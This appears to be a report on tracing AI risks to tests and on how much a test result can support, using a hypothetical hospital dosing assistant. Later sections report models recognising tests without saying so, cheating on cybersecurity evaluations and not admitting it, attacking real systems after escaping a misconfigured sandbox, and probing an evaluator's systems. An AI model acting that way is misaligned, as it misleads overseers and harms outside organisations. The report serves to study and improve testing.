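The example is hypothetical, and the only part of it that has been directly observed is that language models can give patients unsafe medical answers or fail to tell them how urgent a problem is. The old blood test and the 60-minute limit are invented, and Mirto and colleagues warn against adopting that limit in practice. A real team would have to derive its limit from a hazard analysis, then check how often the limit blocks sound advice and how often it lets unsafe advice through. It would also need different limits for different data, since a patient's date of birth, for example, doesn't go out of date. Recent data can also be wrong, even a result from five minutes ago.

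In the story, a patient recovering from an operation sends a message about a new symptom. The agent fetches the patient's chart and a kidney function test that is 105 minutes old. The runtime check should stop the agent there. Mirto and colleagues then describe what would follow if it didn't. The agent classes the symptom as routine discomfort, although it reaches a different verdict when the same message is worded slightly differently. It drafts a change to the patient's medication without alerting the staff. It records the episode as resolved but doesn't note which data it used. The follow-up task reaches the nurses as low priority and misses the shift handover.

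Each component in this episode could pass its own tests. The retrieval tool could return well-formed records, the classifier could meet its accuracy target, and the message could read well. A matrix that linked the hazard only to those tests would show the risk as covered. The test scenario therefore has to run the whole episode, from the patient's message to the advice.

A runtime check and a test provide different evidence. If the log shows no blocked advice for a month, the data may always have been fresh, or the check may have stopped working. In the test scenario, the testers know that the result is too old, so if the advice isn't blocked, the check is faulty. Mirto and colleagues combine scenario results, check logs and intervention records to support their claim, and argue that observing a system or intervening in it is not by itself evidence for a claim.

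A conventional matrix is most likely to leave out the events that invalidate the claim. For example, the hospital's record system might start storing the time somebody last opened a result instead of the time the laboratory produced it. The check would then read the new timestamp and let through results that are days old. Since neither the agent nor the check would have changed, nobody would have a reason to repeat the test without a recorded link between the claim and the data format.

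Even this careful example links one monitor to the wrong requirement. Mirto and colleagues enter both the freshness check and a rule about when to alert clinical staff as monitors of the 60-minute requirement. But the failure to alert staff does not depend on the age of the data. As they point out, it would happen with a fresh blood test too, so it needs its own hazard, requirement and claim.

### A security product with 1,775 links

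*Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger graph, built for a commercial product. The Cypriot firm Clone Systems built it to prepare its product SEUXDR for the Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices. SEUXDR monitors customers' computers for attacks, and a language model processes the alerts and selects a response. Six engineers started the work in October 2025, and three of the paper's five authors are from the company.

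They identified 30 risks and rated 12 critical, 14 high and four medium. They linked these risks to 65 controls (mitigations, in this report's terms) and 25 policies, which together address 27 (64%) of the 42 objectives that their compliance software lists for the Act. Like the 90% above, this percentage does not show how serious the gaps are. The graph, which also includes the product's components, has 1,775 links.

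Nobody could keep track of so many links in a spreadsheet, but the number is also a reason for caution. There are about 12 links for every risk, control, policy and objective, and the more links an item has, the less a reader learns from any one of them.

Koutidis and colleagues follow two threads from end to end, one of which starts with the language model. The risk is "emergent properties" of AI and autonomous technologies, which they rate as critical. Ten AI-specific controls apply to it, along with ordinary ones such as approval for privileged actions and tracking of changes to the playbook that governs the model's responses. Three company policies document the controls. At least one of the AI controls is linked to the Act's requirement to minimise negative impact. As evidence, the team has logs of the model's decisions, records of human approvals, a report on a test of the kill switch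 and a plan for undoing the model's actions.

This thread has an entry at every level, but it starts from a risk too vague for any test result to contradict. "Emergent properties" doesn't specify a sequence of events or who would be harmed. The kill-switch report is evidence that an operator can stop the model. The logs could show how often the model chooses a harmful response, but only if someone judged the decisions against a stated limit. For example, the logs could be used to test the requirement that "the model must not disconnect a working server in more than one of 1,000 false alarms."

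The graph has five types of item (assets, risks, controls, policies and objectives), but none for tests. The engineers keep test reports in an index of evidence and attach them to the graph's items, so finding controls that no test covers would mean searching the attachments.

The work was still useful to the company. Most of the gaps it exposed were in the documentation, where a control existed but nobody had approved the policy or filed the evidence. The engineers also rehearsed the Act's 24-hour deadline for an early warning about a security flaw that attackers are exploiting. They invented a flaw, followed the links from the affected component to the relevant objective, and drafted the notification well within the deadline. They found that only one person had an account on the reporting portal and that nobody had written down how to get legal approval. Koutidis and colleagues caution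 that matching controls to objectives demonstrates preparedness but doesn't guarantee that a product conforms to the law.

### Where the chain breaks in a learned system

The freshness check in the medical example can be ordinary code, so a trace link could lead to the line that compares a timestamp with the 60-minute limit. No line of code contains the agent's judgement that a symptom is routine, because that judgement comes from a trained model.

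Bloomfield and colleagues treat the training data as the source of most of a learned component's detailed requirements, much as engineers might treat a mathematical model from which a tool generates code. A requirement can therefore be linked to data. Suppose a self-driving car must recognise pedestrians in fog. The team can mark a group of foggy images in both the training set and the test set as belonging to that hazard. The marks are only for the record and are not used in training. They show that the team included foggy scenes and tested them, but not that the car can handle fog in general. Bloomfield and colleagues think it is probably impossible to trace a requirement further, to a specific response or line of code in the learned component.

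Checking a change to a model takes more work than checking a change to ordinary code. When an engineer edits ten lines of ordinary code, traceability links show which requirements depend on those lines and which tests to repeat. Retraining can alter a model's behaviour anywhere, so the team has to assume that it affects every requirement that relies on the model. Tracing backwards from the model to its requirements is also harder. A model can have abilities that no requirement calls for and, unlike orphaned code, these aren't in a separate place where a reviewer could find them.

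Since nobody can inspect the link itself, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest gathering evidence about what goes into the model and what comes out. Reviewers check that there is enough training data, and that it is good, secure and similar to what the system will encounter in use. If the system learns from rewards and penalties, they check that these are consistent and that the system can't gain rewards through a shortcut. Performance requirements, such as a maximum number of false alarms, need a suitable measure and a clear threshold. The team can also compare its design with those used for similar tasks, and should show that its reviewers have the right expertise. Bloomfield and colleagues had also examined mathematical proofs that a small change to an input leaves a model's output unchanged, and concluded that such proofs added little confidence for uses such as self-driving cars.

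Many companies cannot even link their requirements to training data. If the dosing assistant runs on another provider's general-purpose language model, its makers probably can't see what data the model was trained on. They instead link the requirement to the instructions they give the model, the code around it and the tests, so it matters more which claims the test results can support.

They can also enforce some requirements with ordinary code instead of relying on the model. In the medical example, the software blocks advice based on old data regardless of the model's output, so the requirement can be traced to code that an engineer can read. This works for the age of a blood test, which a program can measure, but not for deciding whether a symptom is routine.

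### What studies of ordinary software found

All these links take time to create and maintain. The best evidence that they are worth the effort comes from conventional software. Mäder and Egyed (2015), in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, ran a controlled experiment in which 71 people repeated real maintenance tasks from two software projects that other people had developed. They had trace links for only half the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper, so the results would depend less on programming skill. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

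The design is strong because the same kind of task appeared with and without links. But the 24% saving applies only to the task itself, and a company must also pay someone to create the links and keep them accurate. The result probably carries over to the ordinary code around an AI model, such as retrieval programs, filters and runtime checks, but an engineer who needs to change the model's own behaviour has no equivalent place in the code to go to.

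In a follow-up study, summarised in *The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015), Rempel and Mäder measured how far the existing links for each component of medium to large open-source projects would support a given development activity. They found a significant relationship between this measure and the number of defects in the component. Mäder concludes that traceability affects the defect rate. The earlier experiment makes that plausible, but the follow-up study was observational, and developers who keep good links may also be more careful in other ways. The method is also hard to apply to a trained model, because its mistakes don't belong to separate components.

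Rempel interviewed people from 17 industrial projects, in fields from insurance to avionics, and worked out which types of link each project's goals required. All of the projects had the required types of item, such as requirements and tests, but every project lacked at least one required type of link between them, and the worst lacked eight.

Rempel also checked four software projects, at least three of them open source, against guidelines for safety-critical software. The table compares the links each project had with what was missing under DO-178B, the predecessor of today's standard for airborne software:

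| Project | What it makes | Links present | Links or paths missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPCASED-SAM | Modelling tools | 250 | 3,488 |
| TOPCASED-REQ | A tool for tracing requirements | 56 | 2,115 |
| GeneAuto | A converter from models to program code | 209 | 1,550 |
| RAMI | A network module for Linux | 553 | 1,451 |

Even the project that was building a traceability tool fell far short. The totals overstate the problem, because one missing type of link can break hundreds of paths, and each project lacked seven types of link or path altogether. Rempel had no access to RAMI's test cases, so some of its links may exist but not be public. But an earlier round of this research also found that none of the seven safety-critical systems it covered fully conformed to its guidelines.

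Rempel cites an analysis of the traceability information that manufacturers sent to the US Food and Drug Administration when seeking approval for medical devices. The manufacturers all tried to follow the agency's guidance, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies, including missing paths, redundant links, and links too coarse or too fine to explain anything.

It is less certain whether such gaps lead to accidents. Rempel asked 17 people with experience of safety-critical software whether a missing type of link indicates a safety risk. Their answers averaged 1.4 on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The average for wrong links was only 0.1, which is surprising because a wrong link can make an untested risk look tested. These are opinions, and the study did not count accidents or injuries.

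The findings about incomplete records probably apply to AI more directly than those about speed or defects, because they concern organisations' habits rather than the structure of code. An AI provider also has to connect requirements to tests, and must link both to datasets, instructions and model versions, which may change every few weeks.

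## How much a test result can support

When the dosing assistant's testers repeated their test with 200 planted guidelines, the assistant quoted no old doses. The record links that result to the 24-hour requirement, but readers could take it to support four quite different claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The testers saw no failure | An accurate account of the run, and a way of grading answers that would have caught a failure |
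| The assistant passed the test suite | The same, plus a pass mark fixed in advance and a result for every test, including crashes and refusals |
| The assistant will rarely quote an old dose on the wards | Enough independent tests, drawn from the questions doctors really ask, on the version they will use |
| The assistant cannot quote an old dose | A proof that covers every possible input, and good reason to believe the proof's assumptions |

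Someone approving a release usually wants to know whether the assistant will rarely fail in use. Passing its tests doesn't settle that, though readers can easily assume it does.

Testing can't show that a failure is impossible unless the testers can try every input, and nobody can try every question a doctor might type. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out what a guarantee would take: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, and a proof connecting the two. The dosing team might manage this for a small piece of ordinary code, by proving that the assistant never retrieves a guideline that the publisher's list marks as replaced. But the proof would assume that the list is right, and it wouldn't cover an old dose that the language model remembers from its training. For AI agents as a whole, developers can't yet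 guarantee the intended behaviour, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

### The rule of three

The claim that failures will be rare can be given a number. Suppose the assistant quotes an old dose in a fraction *p* of cases, and each test is independent of the others. The chance that one test is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* tests are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

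(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, when no test fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests. With 200 tests and no failures, the limit is 1.5%. If the wards ask 1,000 questions a month about drugs whose guidelines have been replaced, the test result is consistent with up to 15 answers a month that give the old dose.

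The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If a team always calculates its limits this way, the true failure rate will exceed the limit at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this assistant's rate is below 1.5%, because that chance also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the test.

The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The difference matters for small samples, where ten clean tests give 26% rather than 30%. A different confidence level changes only the 0.05. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying control software that learns by trial and error, calculates that 45 clean runs are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

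The number of tests needed grows quickly as the failure gets rarer. The figures in this table come from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026). The middle column uses 520 tests because that is the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 tests are all clean | Clean tests needed to rule this rate out |
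|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Kaur uses these numbers to argue against people who dismiss safety benchmarks. A clean run of 520 tests is strong evidence that a failure happens less than once in 100 tries, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a failure happens once in 10,000 tries, because most systems with that fault would also pass. For the rarest and most catastrophic harms, Kaur recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

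One failure in 3,000 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. To get back to 1 in 1,000, the team would need roughly 4,740 tests in total with only that one failure.

### Ten groups of users

Suppose the team runs 3,000 tests without a failure, split evenly between ten hospital departments. The upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% for the assistant as a whole, but 1% for each department, because each has only 300 tests. The assistant could be failing once in 100 times in the children's ward, where doses depend on weight, and still produce the same overall result. Showing a rate below 0.1% for every department would take about 30,000 tests.

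Even the 1% is slightly optimistic, because each department's limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low. With ten departments, the chance that at least one limit is too low could be as high as 40%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) treats this as a general problem in fields where engineers monitor many possible failures and have not yet seen most of them. A simple correction is to calculate each limit at 99.5% confidence, which raises it to about 1.8%.

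A team that can't run 30,000 tests should put more of its tests where failures would be most severe, and report each department's limit beside the overall one.

### Independent tests drawn from real use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, but test writers often produce questions by rewording a few templates. If the assistant handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the others too, so ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated questions. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect:

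design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of questions per template and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a template are, from 0 (no more alike than unrelated questions) to 1 (always the same). With ten questions per template and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 3,000 questions are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones and the limit nearly doubles to 0.19%. Kaur describes this as a rough correction and recommends a statistical model of the clusters where the effect is large.

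The tests must also resemble real use. If testers write neat, complete questions and tired doctors type "warf dose 82F??", then 3,000 clean results set an upper limit on failures only for neat questions. Kaur shows that a clean test run sets no upper limit on failures in use without an assumption linking the tests to that use, since every failure could lie among questions the testers never asked. In a comparison of two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is limited evidence against the benchmarks, because they imitate attackers and the real queries came mostly from ordinary users. As Kaur acknowledges, the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to check them against.

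Deliberate attacks violate the assumptions more thoroughly, so a failure rate averaged over typical requests is a poor guide to what a determined person can achieve. Suppose a public chatbot should refuse to explain how to make a poison, but answers one request in 1,000. An attacker who sends 1,000 independent requests has a 63% chance of at least one success. The attacker can then post the successful wording online, and the chatbot may fail nearly every time someone copies it.

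Developers hire experts to attack their systems, a practice called red teaming. Kaur warns against counting every prompt in an attack as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has carried out one trial. If ten separate attacks all fail, the upper limit on the success rate of similar attacks is 26%, at 95% confidence.

Still, a good campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Kaur gives an example with invented numbers, in which a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. A developer can estimate the 90% figure by having the experts attack a model it knows is unsafe. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never report the results, and without them a reader can't tell whether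 an attack failed because the system was safe or because the attackers weren't very good.

### Whether a benchmark measures the risk

Instead of writing its own tests, the dosing company could link its risk to an existing benchmark, such as a set of questions from medical licensing exams. A high score would show that the model knows a lot of medicine, but not that the assistant uses current guidelines. A model that had memorised an old dose might even score better on an old exam. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

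For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In one of the paper's examples, a maths exam that pupils sit without calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would cope with larger ones.

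*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known risks with predefined triggers. For 79%, the main or only result is the proportion of tests passed. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

A pass rate in a traceability record measures neither the probability of a harm nor its severity. It gives a rude remark the same weight as lethal dosing advice. It also depends on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains, which may have little to do with how often users ask them. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend calling it an "observed frequency" instead of a probability. They also found that only 34% of the benchmarks specify which risks they cover and which they leave out. For the rest, whoever creates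 the trace link has to work that out from the questions.

### Contaminated tests

A model can pass a test because the questions and answers were in its training data. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes this more likely.

Training data that describes safety tests may be enough to make a model score as safer on them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on synthetic documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, without mentioning in their reasoning that they were being tested. As more people publish articles about safety testing, developers may introduce this effect by accident.

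The dosing team contaminated its test in a more ordinary way, by reusing the 200 guidelines after the engineers had studied the two failures. The second result shows that the engineers fixed the two faults they knew about, but it doesn't justify the 1.5% limit, because they had adapted the system to those tests. To justify that limit, the testers need to plant 200 guidelines that the engineers have never seen. Kaur proposes the same remedy on a larger scale, with independent bodies keeping test sets that developers can't see.

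### Graders that miss failures

A test may also find no harmful answers because the grader missed them. Checking 3,000 answers by hand is slow, so developers often have another language model do it. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared such graders with the majority votes of human reviewers on 596 answers to harmful requests. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, but three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65%.

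The upper limit on the failure rate has to allow for failures the grader misses. If the grader catches a fraction *r* of failures, the limit after *n* clean results becomes roughly 3/(*n* × *r*). With 3,000 clean results, a grader that catches 65% of failures raises the limit from 0.1% to 0.15%. A grader that catches 6% raises it to 1.7%, which is higher than the 1.5% limit from 200 clean results with a perfect grader.

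Professional advice may be particularly hard to grade. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models' grades of the same answers. The graders were more consistent on obvious harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. One rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that an AI shouldn't give such advice at all. The study had no human verdicts for comparison, so it shows that the graders disagree but not which is right. The disagreement over advice is partly about what "safe" means, which a better model wouldn't resolve, so the team has to define the word in the grader's instructions.

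Graders also raise false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated graders against 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy often fell close to chance on unfamiliar attacks, models or topics. People labelled only answers that an automated grader had already flagged as harmful, so the study can't show how many harmful answers graders miss, which is the main concern when a test finds none.

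The dosing team can measure how often the grader misses old doses. It can add 50 answers with old doses to the set being graded, count how many the grader catches, and record that number with the test result.

### Models that recognise a test

All these corrections assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as on the wards. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's tests of two successive models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 was better at identifying which interactions had been tests, but it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Developers commonly estimate how often a model recognises tests by searching its written reasoning for such remarks, and that method would suggest that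 recognition had fallen.

Reading a model's internal activity is not yet a dependable alternative. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, while keeping any mention of the test out of its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for interpreting the model's internal activity, all without using the symbol's meaning. None could reliably predict when the symbol would appear, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues.

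It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites one study of open-weight models in which statements about being tested had little effect on the answers, and another in which such statements made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. The effect probably varies with the model and the kind of test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

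Increasing the number of tests from 3,000 to 300,000 doesn't help if the model is more careful whenever it detects a test, because clean results would still only show its careful behaviour. The dosing team could make its tests harder to detect by replaying real questions from the wards unchanged. It could also compare the results with a sample of answers from normal use.

A model can also pass a test in a way the testers didn't intend. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the test software for the answer. The models didn't reliably admit this when asked. AISI's staff therefore read the transcripts before publishing a score, and nobody else can do the same if the record contains only the final score.

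### What the test record must contain

A reader can only make these corrections if the record contains the necessary details. Suppose the dosing team runs a larger test, using real questions from the wards and planting an old guideline for each. The record might look like this:

| Item | Example entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Version 2.3, with a fingerprint of the model, instructions, tools and settings | The result may not hold for any other version |
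| Data | 3,000 questions drawn at random from March's ward logs, none used in development | Shows which uses the result covers, and whether the engineers had seen the questions |
| Settings | Same randomness and retrieval settings as on the wards | Different settings can produce different answers |
| Environment | Isolated copy of the hospital system, checked before the run | The assistant may have had access to something it lacks in use, or the reverse |
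| Grader | Program that compares doses; caught 49 of 50 planted errors | Needed to correct the upper limit |
| Number of runs | One answer to each question, 3,000 in total | Needed to calculate the limit |
| Failures | No old doses; a pharmacist checked six answers that the program couldn't read | Needed to calculate the limit |
| Stopping rule | 3,000 questions, fixed in advance, with no restarts | Shows that the team didn't simply stop at a good moment |

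Few developers publish both the exact number of failures and the exact number of tests behind a result. Kaur examined nine public safety disclosures and found only one result that gave both.

Even exact numbers can be ambiguous, because language models and agents can respond differently to the same input. The model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, reports that four of 328 prompts produced a harmful response. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Kaur points out that readers can calculate the failure rate per prompt but not per response, even though users see individual responses. The dosing team should also avoid counting ten answers to each of 300 questions as 3,000 independent tests.

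The stopping rule is easy to leave out of a test record because it doesn't describe anything that happened during the run. Suppose an assistant fails one test in 100 on average. It has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. If the team starts again after each failed run, for up to ten attempts, the chance of getting a clean run is about 40%, and a record of that run alone would look sound.

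Adding tests after a failure has the same effect, though milder. To avoid wasting effort on hopeless systems, *CORE-RL* suggests testing in stages and continuing only while the target still looks achievable. Suppose a team will accept either no failures in 2,995 tests or, if there is one failure, no more by test 4,740. Each condition is correct by itself at 95% confidence, but together they give a system that fails once in 1,000 times nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. A team testing in stages should therefore fix the stages in advance and use a formula that accounts for them.

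### Checking the stated conditions

A record can contain every item and still be wrong about one of them. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into simulated computers and find a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access. But some machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the test environments.

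In three incidents, the earliest in April, models gained access to three organisations' real systems. They mostly treated those systems as part of the exercise, but one model continued its attack after recognising that its target was real. Neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed the open connection until the review. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts later brought the total to four, all in the same partner's tests.

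The error harmed the organisations and also makes the results harder to interpret. A model with internet access might find a solution online, so its score could overstate its skill. Its behaviour towards real targets is also ambiguous, because its instructions said that it could not reach any. A reader of the test record would have seen the same instructions and had no reason to suspect these problems.

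Anthropic acknowledged in a follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to monitor each run live. It also asks them to confirm that each task can be solved, because a model is more likely to look for a way around an impossible task. In one such case at AISI, a configuration error made a test impossible, and the model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems from an outside service.

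A more ordinary mistake could have the same effect on the dosing team's evidence. If someone accidentally connected the test copy to the live guideline library, the assistant would read the current guidelines instead of the planted ones. It would quote no old doses, so the test would pass without having tested anything. To rule this out, the testers can search the copy for the planted guidelines just before the nightly program starts and save the results with the test record.

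## Showing that a mitigation works and what risk remains

The test with planted guidelines measures how the dosing assistant behaves with its safeguards running. The medical director also needs to know how much each safeguard contributes, because the team lowers its risk estimates based on particular safeguards.

ISO 14971 separates the check that a mitigation is in place from the check that it works. Many records combine the two in a single tick in a column headed "mitigated".

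| Mitigation | Evidence that it is in place | Evidence that it lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks dangerous answers | The settings of the live version show it switched on | Fewer dangerous answers get through with the filter on than with it off |
| Expiry date on printouts | The date appears on the printed page | Observers find fewer expired printouts beside the drug cabinet |
| Pharmacist who checks escalated questions | A rota and a log of completed checks | The pharmacist catches wrong answers that testers have planted |
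| Training for doctors | An attendance list | Trained doctors spot more of the assistant's errors than untrained ones |

A mitigation can also be effective in tests but not implemented everywhere it is needed. For example, a filter may block nearly every dangerous answer in the laboratory but be missing from the hospital's mobile app because an engineer forgot to connect it. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* notes that manufacturers can check implementation during design verification and effectiveness during design validation. The record therefore needs two entries for each mitigation, one for implementation and one for effectiveness, each with its own evidence.

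The right-hand column is much harder to fill than the middle one because it always requires a comparison. If the assistant gives no dangerous answers with a filter on, it might also have given none with the filter off. Testers can usually run the same cases with and without the mitigation. Where they can't, as with staff training, they can compare wards that have had the training with similar wards that haven't.

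### Safer design first, warnings last

Product safety standards rank mitigations by how much they depend on everything else going right. BSI sets out the order in ISO 14971:

1. The manufacturer makes the design inherently safe, so that the hazardous situation cannot occur. For example, nobody can touch the live parts of the equipment.
2. If that isn't possible, the manufacturer adds protective measures, such as covers and alarms, which make the harm less likely or less severe.
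3. If the risk is still too high, the manufacturer gives users information, such as warnings, instructions and training.

The EU AI Act follows the same order for high-risk systems. Under *Article 9*, the Act's rule on risk management, providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". They must then add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate, and provide information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system.

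Suppose the dosing company worries that its assistant might change a patient's prescription by mistake. The safest design gives the assistant no access to the prescribing system. A weaker option lets it propose changes but requires a doctor to approve each one. The weakest is a notice asking doctors to check their patients' prescriptions regularly.

Training a model to avoid a harmful action is harder to place in this order. It changes the design, but the model may still take the action when a request has unusual phrasing, so the hazardous situation can still occur. The team should treat such training like a protective measure and count only the risk reduction that tests show.

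A warning rarely justifies a large reduction in the risk estimate because several things have to happen before it prevents harm. If 80% of doctors notice the warning, 80% of those realise it applies to their patient, and 70% of those act on it, the warning works about 45% of the time. These figures are invented, and the real ones probably fall as doctors see the same warning repeatedly. The warning also doesn't make an overdose less severe. A team that lowers a risk from "likely" to "rare" because of a warning in the manual should support the change with a study of doctors using the product.

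### A filter before and after

The dosing company adds a filter that blocks answers recommending a dangerously high dose. To measure its effect, testers write 1,000 difficult questions, for instance about patients whose kidneys are failing, and find that 200 of the assistant's answers are harmful. They then run the same answers through the filter, which blocks all but ten of the harmful ones.

The rate of harmful answers has fallen from 20% to 1%. The 1% figure is uncertain because it is based on only ten harmful answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The filter stopped 190 of the 200 harmful answers, or 95%, with an interval of 91% to 98%. A cautious team would use the worse end of each interval in its risk estimate.

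Neither percentage is the probability of a harmful answer on the wards, where most questions are easier. If one ward question in 50 is this difficult, and the others never produce a harmful answer, the filter reduces the rate of harmful answers from one in 250 questions to one in 5,000.

The filter also blocks some good answers, because it looks for high doses and certain cancer patients need doses that would be dangerous for anyone else. The testers therefore ask 1,000 routine questions that the assistant ought to answer. It refuses 20 of them without the filter and 70 with it. If doctors ask 1,000 routine questions a day, that means 50 more refusals a day. Some of those doctors will delay treatment, and others will go back to the old printout beside the drug cabinet.

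According to BSI, manufacturers must check that their risk controls don't introduce new risks or affect existing ones. The team should therefore enter "the assistant withholds a correct dose" as a new risk, with its own severity, requirement and test, and link it to the filter that causes it. If the requirement allows the assistant to refuse no more than 3% of routine questions, the filter has failed it. The engineers can make the filter less strict, but they must then repeat both tests because more harmful answers may get through.

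Because of this trade-off, a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a paper by the developers of the Iris filter, compares filters after setting each one to flag no more than 5% of safe items. At that setting, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests and its nearest competitor caught 66.1%. A DeepSeek model had almost the same score as Iris on F1, a common measure that combines misses and false alarms, but it caught only 46.6% of harmful requests under the 5% limit.

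A filter's published results may also concern different harms. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a comparison of content moderation systems, found that specialised filters raised fewer false alarms on average than general-purpose language models. But two of the filters missed many harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of the items it missed were outside its scope. In a traceability record, a link from ShieldGemma to any other type of harm would be unsupported.

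### Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

If one filter isn't good enough, developers can add another. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means using several protections in a row so that the system stays safe even if some of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI needs this approach because no single safety technique is dependable enough. How much safety a second layer adds depends on which cases it catches that the first one misses.

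Suppose filter A misses 10% of harmful answers and filter B misses 20%. Out of 1,000 harmful answers, A lets through 100. If B's misses have nothing to do with A's, B lets through 20% of those 100, so 20 of the 1,000 reach the user:

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%

But the 100 answers that got past A may be the hardest to recognise. If B misses all of them too, 100 reach the user and the combined miss rate is 10%, the same as for A alone. B has then added only cost and false alarms. Given only the two separate miss rates, the combined rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and only a test of both filters together can show what it is.

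Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran such a test on safeguards that check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. The test set included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but both missed 5.2% of the actions, nearly five times as many. A set of fixed rules missed more on its own, 13.4%, but the rules and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

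The rules match patterns in the text, whereas the judges interpret it, so the two plausibly make mistakes on different cases. Two judges may share mistakes even if they come from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a more specialised type of grading model and found that they tended to make the same mistakes, including when the specialised model came from a second vendor.

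Improving one layer of safeguards may not improve the whole set. Yang added extra rules that reduced the rule layer's misses by 20%, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through. The record should therefore link the risk to a test of all the safeguards together and keep single-layer results as supporting detail.

Yang's favourable result for rules and judges also has limits. Nobody tried to defeat the safeguards, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rules alone missed 52.9% of the actions in one unfamiliar collection.

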